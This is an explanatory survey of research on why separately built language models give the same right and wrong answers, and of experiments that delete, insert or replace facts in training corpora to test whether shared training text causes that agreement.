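# Changing the training data to test whether language models agree because of it

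## Why models agree, and why observation alone cannot say

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Many companies and institutes build such models separately, yet the models often give the same answer to a question, and often the same wrong answer. Either the models have arrived at the same picture of the world independently, or they have learned from the same pages. Researchers can try to tell which by removing a fact from the training text, inserting an invented one, or replacing a true statement with a false one, then training a model on the edited text and checking which version it gives.

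### From text to an answer

The text a model learns from is its corpus. The corpus is secret for most commercial models, but the Allen Institute for AI, a US research institute, published the full corpus for its Olmo 3 models. It contains about six trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the models.

Pretraining is the first and longest stage. The model predicts the next token in a passage from the corpus, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) so that the token that actually follows becomes slightly more probable. The program repeats this across the corpus. Pretraining the larger Olmo 3 model, which has 32 billion parameters, took about 47 days on up to 1,024 processors, including two short follow-up stages on selected text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*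 (2025) describes the resulting base model as approximating the distribution of its training text. The procedure favors true statements only to the extent that people tend to write them down.

Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model on a smaller set of text. The Olmo team used it to turn one base model into several products, including one that writes out long chains of reasoning and one that gives short, direct replies. The institute also released intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of all the model's parameters saved at different moments in training, so anyone can put the same question to the same model at different points in its training.

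A language model assigns a probability to each token of a candidate answer, given the question and the tokens before it, and the product of these is the model's probability for the whole answer. In a multiple-choice test, as *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) explains, the evaluator computes this product for every option and takes the highest as the model's answer. Long answers have smaller products because they have more tokens, so *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) also corrects for length. It could do so only for models with public parameters, because the makers of closed models do not expose these probabilities. For closed models, the evaluator has to rely on the text the model generates. This limits experiments that edit the training data, because an edit could raise a false answer's probability from 1% to 30% without making it the model's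 first choice, and only the probabilities would show the change.

### Agreement and error agreement

Agreement is the share of questions on which two models give the same answer. Error agreement is that share among only the questions both models get wrong.

The second measure is needed because the first is nearly useless for finding out why models are alike. Two models that both answer correctly must agree, whatever their history. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) gives the arithmetic. If two models are each 90% accurate and otherwise unrelated, both will be right on about 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the questions. Two unrelated models at 50% accuracy will both be right on only about 25%. Agreement therefore rises with accuracy even when nothing connects the models.

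*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models and grouped the models by how often they chose the same option. The strongest models clustered together regardless of maker. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was closer to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro than to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper takes this as a sign of shared competence more than of shared training lineage. But high accuracy alone would produce part of this clustering. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.905 and Opus 0.869, so if each were right or wrong independently of the other, they would still agree on at least 79% of the questions. Under the same assumption, the two weakest models would both be right on only about 34%.

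Shared wrong answers are more informative than shared right ones because a question has more wrong options than right ones. On a four-option question, two models that err independently and at random will pick the same wrong option a third of the time. With ten options, they will do so a ninth of the time. Chance doesn't explain rates well above these. In the Colombian benchmark, the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

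### The 2025 study of correlated errors

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) made the broadest measurement, in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using three datasets. The first covers 349 models and 12,032 multiple-choice questions, most with ten options, from a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models. The second covers 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions from Helm, a Stanford University leaderboard. For the third, they had 20 models score how well the résumé fit the job description in 1,800 pairs, and labelled 450 of the pairs by hand.

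On the two leaderboards, they computed error agreement for every pair of models. The résumé scores have no wrong options to match, so they took the difference between each model's rating and the human rating, then correlated these differences across models.

| Data | Models | Mean error agreement | Expected by chance | Pairs above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 0.423 | 0.127 | 100% |
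| Helm | 71 | 0.60 | 0.333 | 97.5% |

Some pairs of models agree on their errors far more than average. Two of Meta's Llama models on Helm, one of them a version of the other that also handles images, had an error agreement of 0.97, as one would expect of closely related models. The match between Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X, a model from the company Writer, is harder to explain. Both were wrong on about 22% of the Helm questions, or roughly 3,100, and they gave the same wrong answer on all but about four of these, an error agreement of 0.9987. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. Such close agreement looks more like the result of one model having two names, or one being derived from the other, than of two separate training runs, though nothing public confirms this.

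The study then examined which features of a pair of models go with high error agreement. On the Hugging Face data, a common base architecture (the underlying network design) added about 0.08 and a common developer about 0.07. On Helm, a common developer added only 0.02. Accuracy mattered much more there. The fitted equation gives an agreement of 0.60 for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and about 0.74 when both are one standard deviation above average. Agreement rose with accuracy across companies and architectures. Goel and colleagues found the same trend with a measure that also uses the models' probabilities and subtracts the agreement that accuracy alone would produce.

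All the features together accounted for 34% of the variation between pairs on Hugging Face, 42% on the résumés and 61% on Helm. The features include accuracy, so these figures overstate what common ancestry explains. No variable in the equations measures overlap in training text, and Kim and colleagues could not have included one for most commercial models because the makers do not disclose their training data.

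As the study itself acknowledges, the chance baseline treats all wrong options as equally likely to be chosen. Test writers try to make some wrong options plausible, and an accurate model fails mainly on questions where one of them is very plausible. Accurate models might therefore agree on errors because they err on trickier questions. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) tried to remove this effect. For each pair among 38 models, it estimated how often the other 36 converge on the same wrong option of a given question, and used that as the baseline. Excess agreement fell but remained above chance, at around 0.14 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. The correction may also remove too much. If all 38 models learned the same error from the same web pages, that error is part of the baseline, and the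 method subtracts the effect that a researcher studying shared text would be looking for.

### Two explanations

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known statement of the first explanation. Its name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows of real things on a cave wall. In the hypothesis, the shadows are texts and images. Huh and colleagues argue that a model that must predict a great many of them does best by capturing the structure of the world behind them. They add that few internal arrangements can serve very many tasks at once, that larger models are more likely to find the best of these, and that neural networks tend toward simple solutions. They therefore expect different models to end up alike as they grow.

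The evidence for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis concerns models' representations, the lists of numbers a model uses to encode an input, rather than their answers. Huh and colleagues compared language models with vision models by checking whether both place the same items close together. Better language models matched vision models more closely, even though one kind had learned from text and the other from images. Copied sentences cannot easily explain this result. But the match was only 0.16 on a scale that runs to 1. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger and colleagues, 2026) then corrected such scores for the inflation caused by model size. According to the summary in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the trend toward overall similarity largely disappeared, but models still agreed about which items are near neighbours. Shi,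 Han and colleagues reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) that a detail of the correction can itself erase the overall trend, so the question remains open.

The second, simpler explanation is that models give the same answers because they learned from the same text. Much of that text comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of the web that holds over 300 billion pages according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026). *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) lists GPT, Llama, PaLM, Phi and Jamba, which come from five different companies, as trained on parts of it. Even teams that filter the archive separately keep much of the same material. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) counted 9.19 billion Turkish tokens common to two corpora that independent teams had built.

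Li and colleagues also tested this idea on a small scale by training pairs of image models and pairs of small text generators while varying how much training data each pair shared. Models that shared more data had more similar representations. Sharing more tasks also made representations more similar, which is closer to what Huh and colleagues would predict, and sharing both had the strongest effect. Li and colleagues could vary the task while holding the data fixed in only one image experiment; in the text experiments, models that shared more tasks also shared more text. Their work shows that shared data can make small models' representations more similar, but it does not show that shared data makes large commercial models give the same wrong answers.

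Studies of real models have explained similar patterns in opposite ways. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) found that the errors of four models on questions about writing correlate at about 0.9, and attributes this to the text that all such models draw on. The Colombian study credits shared competence. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, are more careful. They had 15 models estimate quantities that nobody can look up exactly. The models' errors on individual questions correlated at 0.60 to 0.69, even after a correction for their shared tendency to pull estimates toward middling numbers. Fortuna and Bertalanič write that the correlations "do not identify the cause", which could be similar text, the way the questions are built, or mistakes in the answer key that make correct models appear to share an error. Their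 audit of the key suggests that such mistakes play only a minor part. The format of a test can also contribute a little. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, traced the largest shared pattern among 24 models, after overall skill, to a preference for certain answer letters, and most of that to a single small model.

### Why a capital city cannot settle it

Suppose two models both name Canberra as the capital of Australia. The first explanation is that Canberra is the capital, and many kinds of text reflect this fact, such as reports of parliamentary sittings, embassy addresses and ministers' biographies. A model that learns the structure behind this evidence will answer Canberra even if its training data never states the fact directly. The second explanation is that many web pages state the fact directly, both models were trained on those pages, and both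 reproduce the statement.

The two accounts predict the same answer, and more questions of the same sort will not separate them. People wrote the sentence about Canberra because Canberra is the capital. Wherever the corpus records the world accurately, a model that follows the corpus and a model that recovers the world will give identical replies. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) comes close to this point with a more modest reading of the Platonic hypothesis, on which models converge on the structure that generates their observations. For a language model, those observations are the corpus.

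When two models give the same wrong answer, we can rule out that they agree because both are correct, but we still can't tell whether they learned the error from the same text or each inferred it. Suppose both say that Sydney is the capital of Australia. They may have learned this from the same careless pages. But Sydney is Australia's largest city, and in many countries the largest city is the capital, so a model that has learned how countries usually work could make the same mistake without the error ever appearing in its training data.

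Testing whether models repeat errors in the written record, such as popular misconceptions, gives only limited evidence that they agree because of their training data. The corpus contains pages that correct these misconceptions as well as pages that repeat them, and only someone who has the corpus can count either kind. Misconceptions also often spread because they are the natural guess, and a model may make the same guess without copying it from the data.

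The remaining option is to deliberately make the training text disagree with the world. An experimenter can replace Canberra with the provincial city of Ballarat in every passage of a corpus that names Australia's capital, then train a model on the edited corpus. If the model names Ballarat as the capital, it has followed the edited text; if it still names Canberra, it has drawn on evidence that the edit left in place, perhaps reports of parliamentary sittings. A second model, trained in the same way on the unedited corpus, shows what the answer would have been without the change.

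## What a counterfactual corpus is and how its effect is measured

In the Ballarat experiment, D is the original corpus and D′ is the edited copy. D′ is a counterfactual corpus, meaning that it matches D except for the chosen change. The model trained on D is the matched control for the model trained on D′. If the two training runs are otherwise the same, the edit must have caused any difference in the models' answers.

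Some researchers use the term "counterfactual corpus" differently. *Causality for Large Language Models* (2024) uses it for a technique that flips demographic attributes in sentences to balance the training text and make the model fairer. The experiments described here test what a model learns from its text, and the edited corpus can be as inaccurate as the experimenter chooses.

### Four ways to change the text

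An experimenter can remove a fact by deleting the passages that state it or by replacing them with unrelated ones. If the model still answers correctly, it had other evidence. Large deletions also change how often unrelated words appear and what kinds of text remain. *Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025), which gives a general recipe for editing a corpus, mentions an earlier study that had to drop 30% of its corpus to remove the evidence for a set of questions. Changing a few words in each passage avoids these side effects, but the change may be too small to have any effect.

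Inserting an invented fact avoids the problem of prior evidence. For *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024), OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote encyclopedia-style descriptions of things that do not exist, so the model under test could not have seen them before. Invented facts are good for studying how a model learns something new. But they have no true version, so they can't show which version a model gives when its training text contradicts the truth.

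Replacement creates that conflict, for example when Canberra is changed to Ballarat. Its strength depends on the fact. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) sorts about ten thousand false facts by how much the model already knows. Some contradict well-known facts, and others are false but plausible. A third group concerns events from before the model's training data ends, and a fourth concerns later events, about which the model has no earlier knowledge that would conflict with the false fact.

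The remaining option is to keep the false statement and label it as false. A page might state that Ballarat is the capital and then explain that the claim is a hoax. If a model trained on such pages answers "Ballarat" when asked for the capital, the repeated words have had more effect than the label.

### Where in training to make the change

Only training from scratch lets the experimenter control all of the text, but it also takes the most computation. In *Hubble*, a set of models trained with randomly planted texts, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) needed 1,130 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single training processor) to train a 1-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, and 7,620 to train an 8-billion-parameter model on the same amount of text. A comparison needs at least two such runs, one on D and one on D′. The main run for the 70-billion-parameter model in *Apertus* (2025),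 on 15 trillion tokens, used about 6 million GPU-hours, nearly 800 times as many as the 8-billion-parameter run, although the processors were of different types. Experiments from scratch therefore mostly use models much smaller than commercial ones.

A method that takes less computation is to load a checkpoint and continue pretraining from it on edited text. This requires the developer to publish the checkpoints, the text in its original order, and the internal state of the training program, which few developers do. Nadkarni and colleagues used Olmo 2, the predecessor of the Olmo 3 models, and retrained for only 150 or 500 steps at a time. In one step, the program processes one batch of text and adjusts the parameters once. However, the checkpoint has already learned from earlier, unedited text. If a model resumed on the Ballarat text still answers Canberra, it may have learned that from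 a page in an earlier batch. The result also covers only a short stretch of training, and the finished model may differ.

Fine-tuning takes the least compute. In *Reawakening knowledge* (2024), the longest fine-tuning run on a 1-billion-parameter model took about 30 minutes on one GPU. With runs this short, an experimenter can test thousands of claims and many kinds of document. But the model has finished pretraining and already gives Canberra as the capital, so the experiment shows whether new text can displace an established answer, not what the model would have answered if its pretraining corpus had named Ballarat as the capital from the start.

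### Three measures

Let f be a model trained on D and f′ a model trained on D′. Let v be the corpus version of the answer, here Ballarat. Training involves random choices, such as the starting values of the parameters, so the same corpus can produce somewhat different models. P below is the probability over repeated training runs and, where the experiment edits many facts, over the questions about them.

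The effect on a single model, which can be called uptake, is

U = P(f′ answers v) − P(f answers v).

Subtracting the control rate matters most when the false version is a natural guess. Suppose the edit had used Sydney. If 70% of the models trained on the edited text and 20% of the controls answered Sydney, the uptake would be 50 percentage points. Ballarat is a better choice because a control will almost never give it as an answer.

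Accuracy alone can't replace this measure, because a model may become more likely to give both the correct and the corrupted version of a fact. *DATE-LM* (2025) fine-tuned models on a mixture of correct and corrupted facts. Its 1-billion-parameter models then gave more correct answers and more corrupted ones. Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which had probably learned most of the correct facts in pretraining, gave no more correct answers but many more corrupted ones.

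Uptake resembles an older measure. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) compares how well models predict a passage when their training text contained it with how well they predict it when it didn't. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) restates the definition and averages over both the choice of training text and the randomness of training. Instead of training a new pair of models for every passage, researchers can train many models on random subsets of a corpus and, for each passage, compare the models whose subset contained it with those whose subset did not. According to *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, one such study used 400 models and found the largest differences for unusual text, such as passages in capital letters and tables. Ordinary sentences score low because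 models can predict them well without having trained on them. This measure can differ from uptake, since a model may predict a page about Ballarat more accurately after training on it and still answer Canberra when asked for the capital.

For agreement, take two models, f′₁ and f′₂, each trained separately on the edited text:

A = P(f′₁ and f′₂ give the same answer).

The third measure is the share of this agreement that falls on the corpus version:

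S = P(both answer v) / A.

An invented example shows why A alone isn't enough. Suppose a question has two options, one true and one false, and the models err independently. Two models trained on D each give the true answer with probability 0.9. They agree if both are right or both are wrong, so A = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Now suppose two models trained on D′ each give the false answer with probability 0.9. A is again 0.82, but uptake is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and S has risen from about 1% to about 99%.

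| Invented pair of models | Agreement (A) | Share of agreement on the false answer (S) |
|---|---|---|
| Both trained on D | 0.82 | 1% |
| Both trained on D′ | 0.82 | 99% |
| One trained on D, one on D′ | 0.18 | 50% |
| Both trained on D′, each giving the false answer half the time | 0.50 | 50% |

Judged by agreement alone, the edit would seem to have done nothing. Its effect is visible in the mixed pair in the third row, where the two models learned opposite versions and agreement collapses. The last row shows that an edit that only partly succeeds lowers agreement and a stronger edit of the same kind raises it again, so a fall in agreement doesn't mean that the models ignored the edited text.

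The correlated errors in the previous section show that real models don't err independently, so an experimenter has to measure A directly rather than calculate it from U. With only two options, two models that are both wrong must agree, so agreement on Ballarat is weaker evidence than it would be on a question with more options.

### What can spoil the comparison

The unedited corpus is sometimes too weak a control. If D′ adds a thousand documents about Australian capitals, the model may change because it has learned from more text on that subject, whether or not the text is true. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) therefore pairs a corpus of answers that rest on a false outcome with a control corpus of answers that rest on the true one. It also cycles through several wordings of the instructions for the model that writes the answers, so that no single phrasing dominates either corpus.

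Another safeguard is to compare the results with those from an equal number of random edits. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) rewrote the training examples that seemed to have the most influence on how often a model declines to answer. The model's general abilities fell somewhat, but they fell about as much when the rewriting was random. Without that comparison, the loss would have looked like an effect of the chosen examples.

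Another problem is that a search can miss some copies of a fact. A search for "capital" and "Canberra" will miss a page that calls Canberra the seat of the federal government, and the model can still learn the true answer from that page. In insertion experiments, copies already in the corpus make the dose larger than intended. Wei and colleagues searched their corpus for the texts they meant to plant and removed 7,540 matching documents, less than 0.002% of the total. For short texts such as test questions, this would have removed too many documents, so they instead dropped any planted question that already appeared word for word, though neither method would catch a thorough paraphrase.

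Because each pretraining run is expensive, experimenters plant many texts in the same run, and learning one may change how well the model learns another. Hubble's planted texts come from three areas: copyrighted material, private information and test questions. Wei and colleagues trained three extra models, each with texts from only one area, and found that the model with all three behaved like each single-area model on that model's area. They didn't test every possible interaction because they considered it impractical. They also kept the planted texts to 0.08% of the smaller corpus, because earlier work had found that a model's general performance can suffer when repeated text exceeds about 3%.

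Finally, two runs can differ even when the experimenter has changed nothing. Nadkarni and colleagues repeated a stretch of training from the same checkpoint, with the same text in the same order, and got different results each time. They attribute this to the way training divides the work among GPUs. Across three such reruns, the standard deviation of accuracy on their selected questions was 0.8 to 4.9 percentage points, depending on the model and the test. A two-point change caused by an edit could easily be too small to distinguish from that variation. The usual solution is to repeat both the edited and the unedited run several times and compare the averages.

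### The effect of a single passage

Speck and Shepard (2026) removed this noise at a small scale in *Learned, Then Lost* to measure what one passage contributes when a model trains on it once. They pretrained 32 models with 124 million parameters each, using the design of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2, on about 2.5 billion tokens of web text. Each run had 9,536 steps, with a batch of 256 rows of text per step. At step 200, they replaced one row with a row containing a 194-token passage.

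There were four versions of the experiment, each run with eight different seeds (a seed is a number that fixes the starting parameters and the order of the text):

- a true passage about Jimmie Nicol, who stood in for Ringo Starr as the Beatles' drummer in 1964 and whose full name occurs four times in the training text;
- a false passage about Gizmo Harrington, an invented pianist for the Beatles whose name never occurs there;
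- a string of random keyboard characters;
- no replacement at all, which gave an otherwise identical "twin" for comparison.

Speck and Shepard matched the two prose passages so that swapping in either one would change the direction and size of that step's adjustment by almost the same amount. For each seed, they checked on two machines that all four models had identical parameters at step 199.

At step 200, the passage made up only 0.074% of the tokens the models had to predict. Only the random characters made the prediction error on the whole batch detectably different from the twin's. The two prose passages gave slightly different errors from each other in all eight seeds, but the models were still identical at that point, so this shows only that one passage was harder to predict than the other.

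After fifty training steps, the models trained on each passage predicted it better than the models trained on the other passage did. The gain was 0.039 nats per token for the Harrington passage and 0.044 for the Nicol passage, and it appeared in all eight seeds for both. A nat is a unit of log-probability, and a gain of 0.04 makes each token about 4% more probable on average. A token with a probability of 10% would rise to about 10.4%, which would rarely change which answer a model ranks first.

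By the end of training, Speck and Shepard could no longer detect the gain. The remaining differences were +0.0095 nats for the Harrington passage and −0.0093 nats for the Nicol passage, neither distinguishable from zero. The evidence that the gain faded is stronger for Harrington, where the experiment had a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.025 nats and so would probably have detected a gain of the original size. For Nicol, the corresponding threshold was 0.079 nats, well above the original gain, so some of that gain could have remained undetected.

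The choice of control affected the result. The replaced row differed from the twin's row in all 1,024 tokens, while the rows with the two prose passages differed from each other only in the passage. Speck and Shepard therefore compared the models trained on one passage with those trained on the other. Comparing with the twin would have misled them, because at the end of training the largest gap from the twin was on a passage that the model had never trained on. They attribute this to a drift common to all the models with a replaced row.

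The parameters drifted far apart. By the end, the distance between a model with a replaced row and its twin was about 44% of the distance between two models with different seeds, and the random characters moved the parameters about as far as the prose did. But Speck and Shepard found no detectable difference between the two prose groups in how well they predicted fresh text, so the distance between two models' parameters is a poor measure of what an edit taught them.

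The experiment covers one pair of passages, one moment of insertion and one small model. Speck and Shepard measured how well a model predicts the passage, but they did not ask the models who played piano for the Beatles, so they did not measure uptake. Because the Nicol passage was both true and about someone mentioned elsewhere in the corpus, the experiment also can't separate the effect of truth from that of familiarity. Each run took 9.8 hours. Speck and Shepard write that with the same budget again, they would test more pairs of passages instead of more seeds.

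## Removing the evidence for a fact

If a model knows a fact only because its training text states it, removing the statement should remove the fact. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) ran an early test of this on a large corpus in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. They first looked at how a model's accuracy correlates with the number of relevant documents in its training corpus. For each question in TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, they counted the documents that name both the subject of the question and the answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about the city where Dante was born. BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about ten such documents and more than 55% when there were about ten thousand.

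Rare questions might simply be harder. On a second set of questions, Kandpal and colleagues found that human raters did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. But the raters had the background text in front of them, so this shows only that the rare questions are not harder to understand. People answering from memory might well find them harder.

They first trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a 305-gigabyte collection of filtered English web pages. They then sorted the TriviaQA questions into bands by number of relevant documents (1 to 10, 10 to 100, and so on), drew 100 questions from each band, deleted every document relevant to those questions, and trained a second model from scratch on the rest. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that had many relevant documents. Both models did badly on questions that had few, so the deletion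 made little difference there.

The deletion took out about 30% of C4, so the second model also trained for 30% fewer steps and was slightly worse overall. Kandpal and colleagues tried to allow for this by comparing the models only on the questions whose documents they had removed, but a generally weaker model would be weaker on those questions too. A third model, trained on C4 without a random 30% of its pages, would have separated the effect of removing those documents from the effect of training less. Much of the deleted text also had little to do with the questions. When they read a sample of 300 matched documents, 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant.

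The document counts also help explain why separately built models agree. Kandpal and colleagues ranked the TriviaQA questions by the number of relevant documents in each of five corpora, including C4, Wikipedia and two large mixed collections. The rank correlations between corpora ran from 0.87 to 0.97. The same facts are therefore common or rare in text that different teams collect separately, so their models will tend to learn and miss the same facts even when they share no training pages.

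### Rewriting a short stretch of training

Nadkarni and colleagues avoid the loss of training steps by replacing documents instead of deleting them. They select test items, match training documents to them, modify those documents, and repeat the part of training that used them.

The main experiment uses facts from a dataset called ParaRel. Each consists of a subject, a relation and an object, such as France, capital city and Paris, and the model has to rank the right object above a list of other candidates. Nadkarni and colleagues used the saved checkpoints of Olmo 2 to find when the model learned each fact. They counted a fact as learned at a checkpoint if the model got it wrong at every earlier checkpoint and right from that one until a fixed later point in training. This gave them between 62 and 367 facts for each stretch of training they edited.

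They then searched the text the model had processed just before that checkpoint, using two matching rules. The narrow rule, which selects documents containing both the subject and the object, matched 0.5% to 4.7% of the documents, depending on the model and the stretch of text. The broad rule, which selects documents containing either one, matched 17.3% to 43.7%.

Finally, they replaced the matched documents with unrelated ones from the next stretch of training, nearly always of exactly the same length, and resumed training from the checkpoint before the edit. The 1-billion-parameter model trained for 500 steps and the 7-billion-parameter model for 150. They ran each condition, including the one with unedited text, five times to average out random differences between runs.

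Removing the documents that contain both names lowered accuracy on the selected facts, but it stayed 30.7 to 66.5 percentage points above a baseline that always gives the most common object for the relation. Removing every document that contains either name completely suppressed learning of the selected facts, in both models and at every stretch tested. Accuracy on the other facts in the dataset hardly changed in either case.

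The stable accuracy on other facts is good evidence that the edit did not simply damage the model. But the control is imperfect, because the model had only just learned the selected facts, and these may be easier to disturb than facts it had known for longer. When an edit replaces up to 44% of the documents, some of the accuracy loss on the selected facts could come from the size of the change rather than the missing evidence. Replacing the same number of random documents and testing the same facts would show how much.

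The gap between the two rules has more than one explanation. The search looks for exact strings, so the narrow rule misses a page that calls Paris "the French capital" without using the word "France", even though that page states the fact outright. The broad rule removes that page, but it also removes pages that never state the fact and only make it easier to infer, such as a page on the ministries of Paris. Because the broad rule removes both kinds of page, the experiment doesn't show which kind let models learn the fact under the narrow rule.

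A smaller experiment supports the view that the pair of names matters. Nadkarni and colleagues replaced the matched documents with documents about the same relation between a different pair, such as another country and its capital. Accuracy fell about as much as it did with unrelated replacements, so having less text about capitals in general does not explain the loss.

They also ran the experiment in reverse. They took facts that the model would normally learn in the next stretch and moved the documents containing both names from that stretch into the current one. This changed between 1.3% and 9.9% of the documents. Accuracy on those facts rose well above the baseline in every case but never reached 100%, even though the model had learned all of them by the next checkpoint in the original run. Documents containing both names therefore help a model learn a fact, but the model also relies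 on something else in the text.

### Questions without a pair of names

Many test questions can't be reduced to two names that a program can search for, so Nadkarni and colleagues used two search methods, BM25 and DPR, for three sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU covers 57 subjects, while OpenBookQA and SciQ contain exam-style science questions. BM25 scores documents by the words they share with the question and its answer. DPR uses trained models to turn both texts into lists of numbers and compares those. The researchers replaced the 1,000 highest-scoring documents for each question, in total between 3.5% and 21.3% of the documents in the stretch of training data. The table gives the mean accuracy, in percent, over three runs.

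| Model and test | Unedited text | BM25 matches replaced | DPR matches replaced | Majority baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, MMLU | 89.8 | 76.0 | 86.0 | 26.9 |
| 1 billion parameters, OpenBookQA | 88.7 | 70.2 | 78.0 | 27.6 |
| 1 billion parameters, SciQ | 89.8 | 48.3 | 59.4 | 25.0 |
| 7 billion parameters, MMLU | 84.8 | 46.8 | 57.1 | 26.9 |
| 7 billion parameters, OpenBookQA | 78.0 | 65.3 | 70.0 | 27.6 |
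| 7 billion parameters, SciQ | 80.6 | 50.6 | 55.0 | 25.0 |

Nadkarni and colleagues chose questions the model had just learned to answer, yet when they repeated the same training on the unedited text, the model got 10% to 22% of them wrong (first column of results). Without these reruns, those errors would have looked like an effect of the edit.

Every replacement lowered accuracy, but never to the baseline. Removing BM25 matches always lowered accuracy more than removing DPR matches, which suggests that BM25 is better at finding the documents that matter. The OpenBookQA results come from only 47 questions for the smaller model and 50 for the larger. Moving relevant documents forward raised accuracy by 7.5 to 47.5 points with BM25. With DPR, the change ranged from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 37.7.

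Nadkarni and colleagues checked the matches by giving OpenAI's GPT-5 a sample of questions with the top 20 documents for each. GPT-5 judged that 9.8% to 61.3% of the documents contained enough information to answer the question, and that 39.8% to 91.8% were at least on the same topic, depending on the dataset and search method. One of the researchers labelled a smaller sample by hand and agreed with GPT-5 only moderately (0.54 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Filtering with such an imprecise search removes many pages that don't state the answer and probably misses some that do.

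The recipe also works for changes of wording. Nadkarni and colleagues tested gender bias with pairs of sentences that contain two professions and a pronoun, as when a developer argues with a designer "because she did not like the design". The model has to say whom the pronoun refers to. They selected pairs that the model got right when the pronoun fitted the stereotype and wrong when it didn't, then reversed the stereotyped pronouns in training documents that mention those professions. The edits altered only 0.4% to 0.7% of the tokens, but a few hundred training steps on the edited text narrowed the gap in accuracy for both models and both genders. Each test used between 18 and 91 pairs, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

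### Facts removed from Persian but not from English

In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) measured the influence of what a model learned before a checkpoint, which is unwanted when Nadkarni and colleagues resume training from one. They took a 572-million-parameter model trained on English text and code, continued training it on about 60 billion tokens of Persian web text, and tested whether it could answer in Persian about facts it had seen only in English. To keep the model from forgetting its English facts, they mixed in about 8 billion tokens from the original English and code corpora. They assembled 500 facts for the test, such as Albert Einstein's death in Princeton, and a native speaker wrote the Persian test sentences.

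The experiment uses several versions of the Persian text. One omits every sentence that names both the subject and the object of a fact. Another omits every sentence that names the subject at all. A third replaces the sentences that name the subject with neutral ones that still include the name, so the model sees it written in Persian. The control version omits randomly chosen sentences that add up to roughly as much text as the subject sentences, but keeps every sentence that names a subject or an object from the test.

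For each fact, the model chose between the correct object and four wrong ones. The wrong ones were chosen to be close to the truth, such as a country's largest city when that city isn't the capital, so the model couldn't succeed just by linking a Persian name with Iranian cities. The last column of the table covers only the facts that the same model got wrong in English.

| Persian training text | Share removed | Accuracy in Persian | Accuracy in Persian on facts wrong in English |
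|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 26.0% | 24.1% |
| Complete | 0% | 46.6% | 32.1% |
| No sentences naming both subject and object | 0.61% | 40.0% | 30.1% |
| No sentences naming the subject | 8.50% | 32.4% | 24.4% |
| Neutral sentences in place of subject sentences | 8.09% | 28.0% | 19.7% |
| Random sentences removed | 7.79% | 47.2% | 30.1% |

Unlike the retraining by Kandpal and colleagues, this experiment included a random-removal control. Removing 7.79% of the text at random did not change accuracy, while removing the text that named the subjects, 8.50% of the total, lowered it by 14 points. The smaller quantity of training text therefore can't explain the drop.

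The control also helps in reading the third row. After Oji and colleagues removed the sentences that name both subject and object, the model still did far better than the model with no Persian training. Transfer from English is unlikely to explain all of this advantage, because accuracy fell by a further 7.6 points when they removed every subject sentence and kept the English training the same. The last column supports this, since it covers facts that the model got wrong in English and so could hardly have transferred. The model without the joint sentences still got 30.1% of these facts right in Persian, compared with 24.4% when all subject sentences were gone, which is almost exactly the figure for the model with no Persian training. Oji and colleagues suspect that the model had pieced facts together across sentences, as when one sentence names Einstein and the next says only that he died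 in Princeton.

Removing all subject sentences has a side effect, however. The model never sees Einstein's name in Persian script, so it may fail to answer because it doesn't recognize the name, even if it learned in English where he died. The version with neutral sentences was meant to test this. Restoring the name lowered accuracy when the model had to complete statements, as the table shows, but raised it by 2.9 points in a question-and-answer format. Oji and colleagues suggest that the many repetitive sentences may have weakened what the model knew about the person or harmed its training more generally.

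The model does seem to use some facts learned from English when it answers in Persian. With all subject sentences removed from the Persian text, it answered correctly in Persian on 39.9% of the facts it knew in English and 24.4% of those it didn't. For the model with no Persian training, the figures were 27.5% and 24.1%. Accuracy depended on how often the subject occurred in the English text. It was near the floor for subjects with fewer than 1,000 English mentions and 46% to 51% for those with between 100,000 and 10 million.

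### When a fact survives

Suppose an experimenter searches the training data for passages linking Canberra with Australia's capital, deletes them, and trains a model on the rest. If the model still answers Canberra, the search may have missed some passages, other documents may imply the answer, or the model may have learned it in earlier training.

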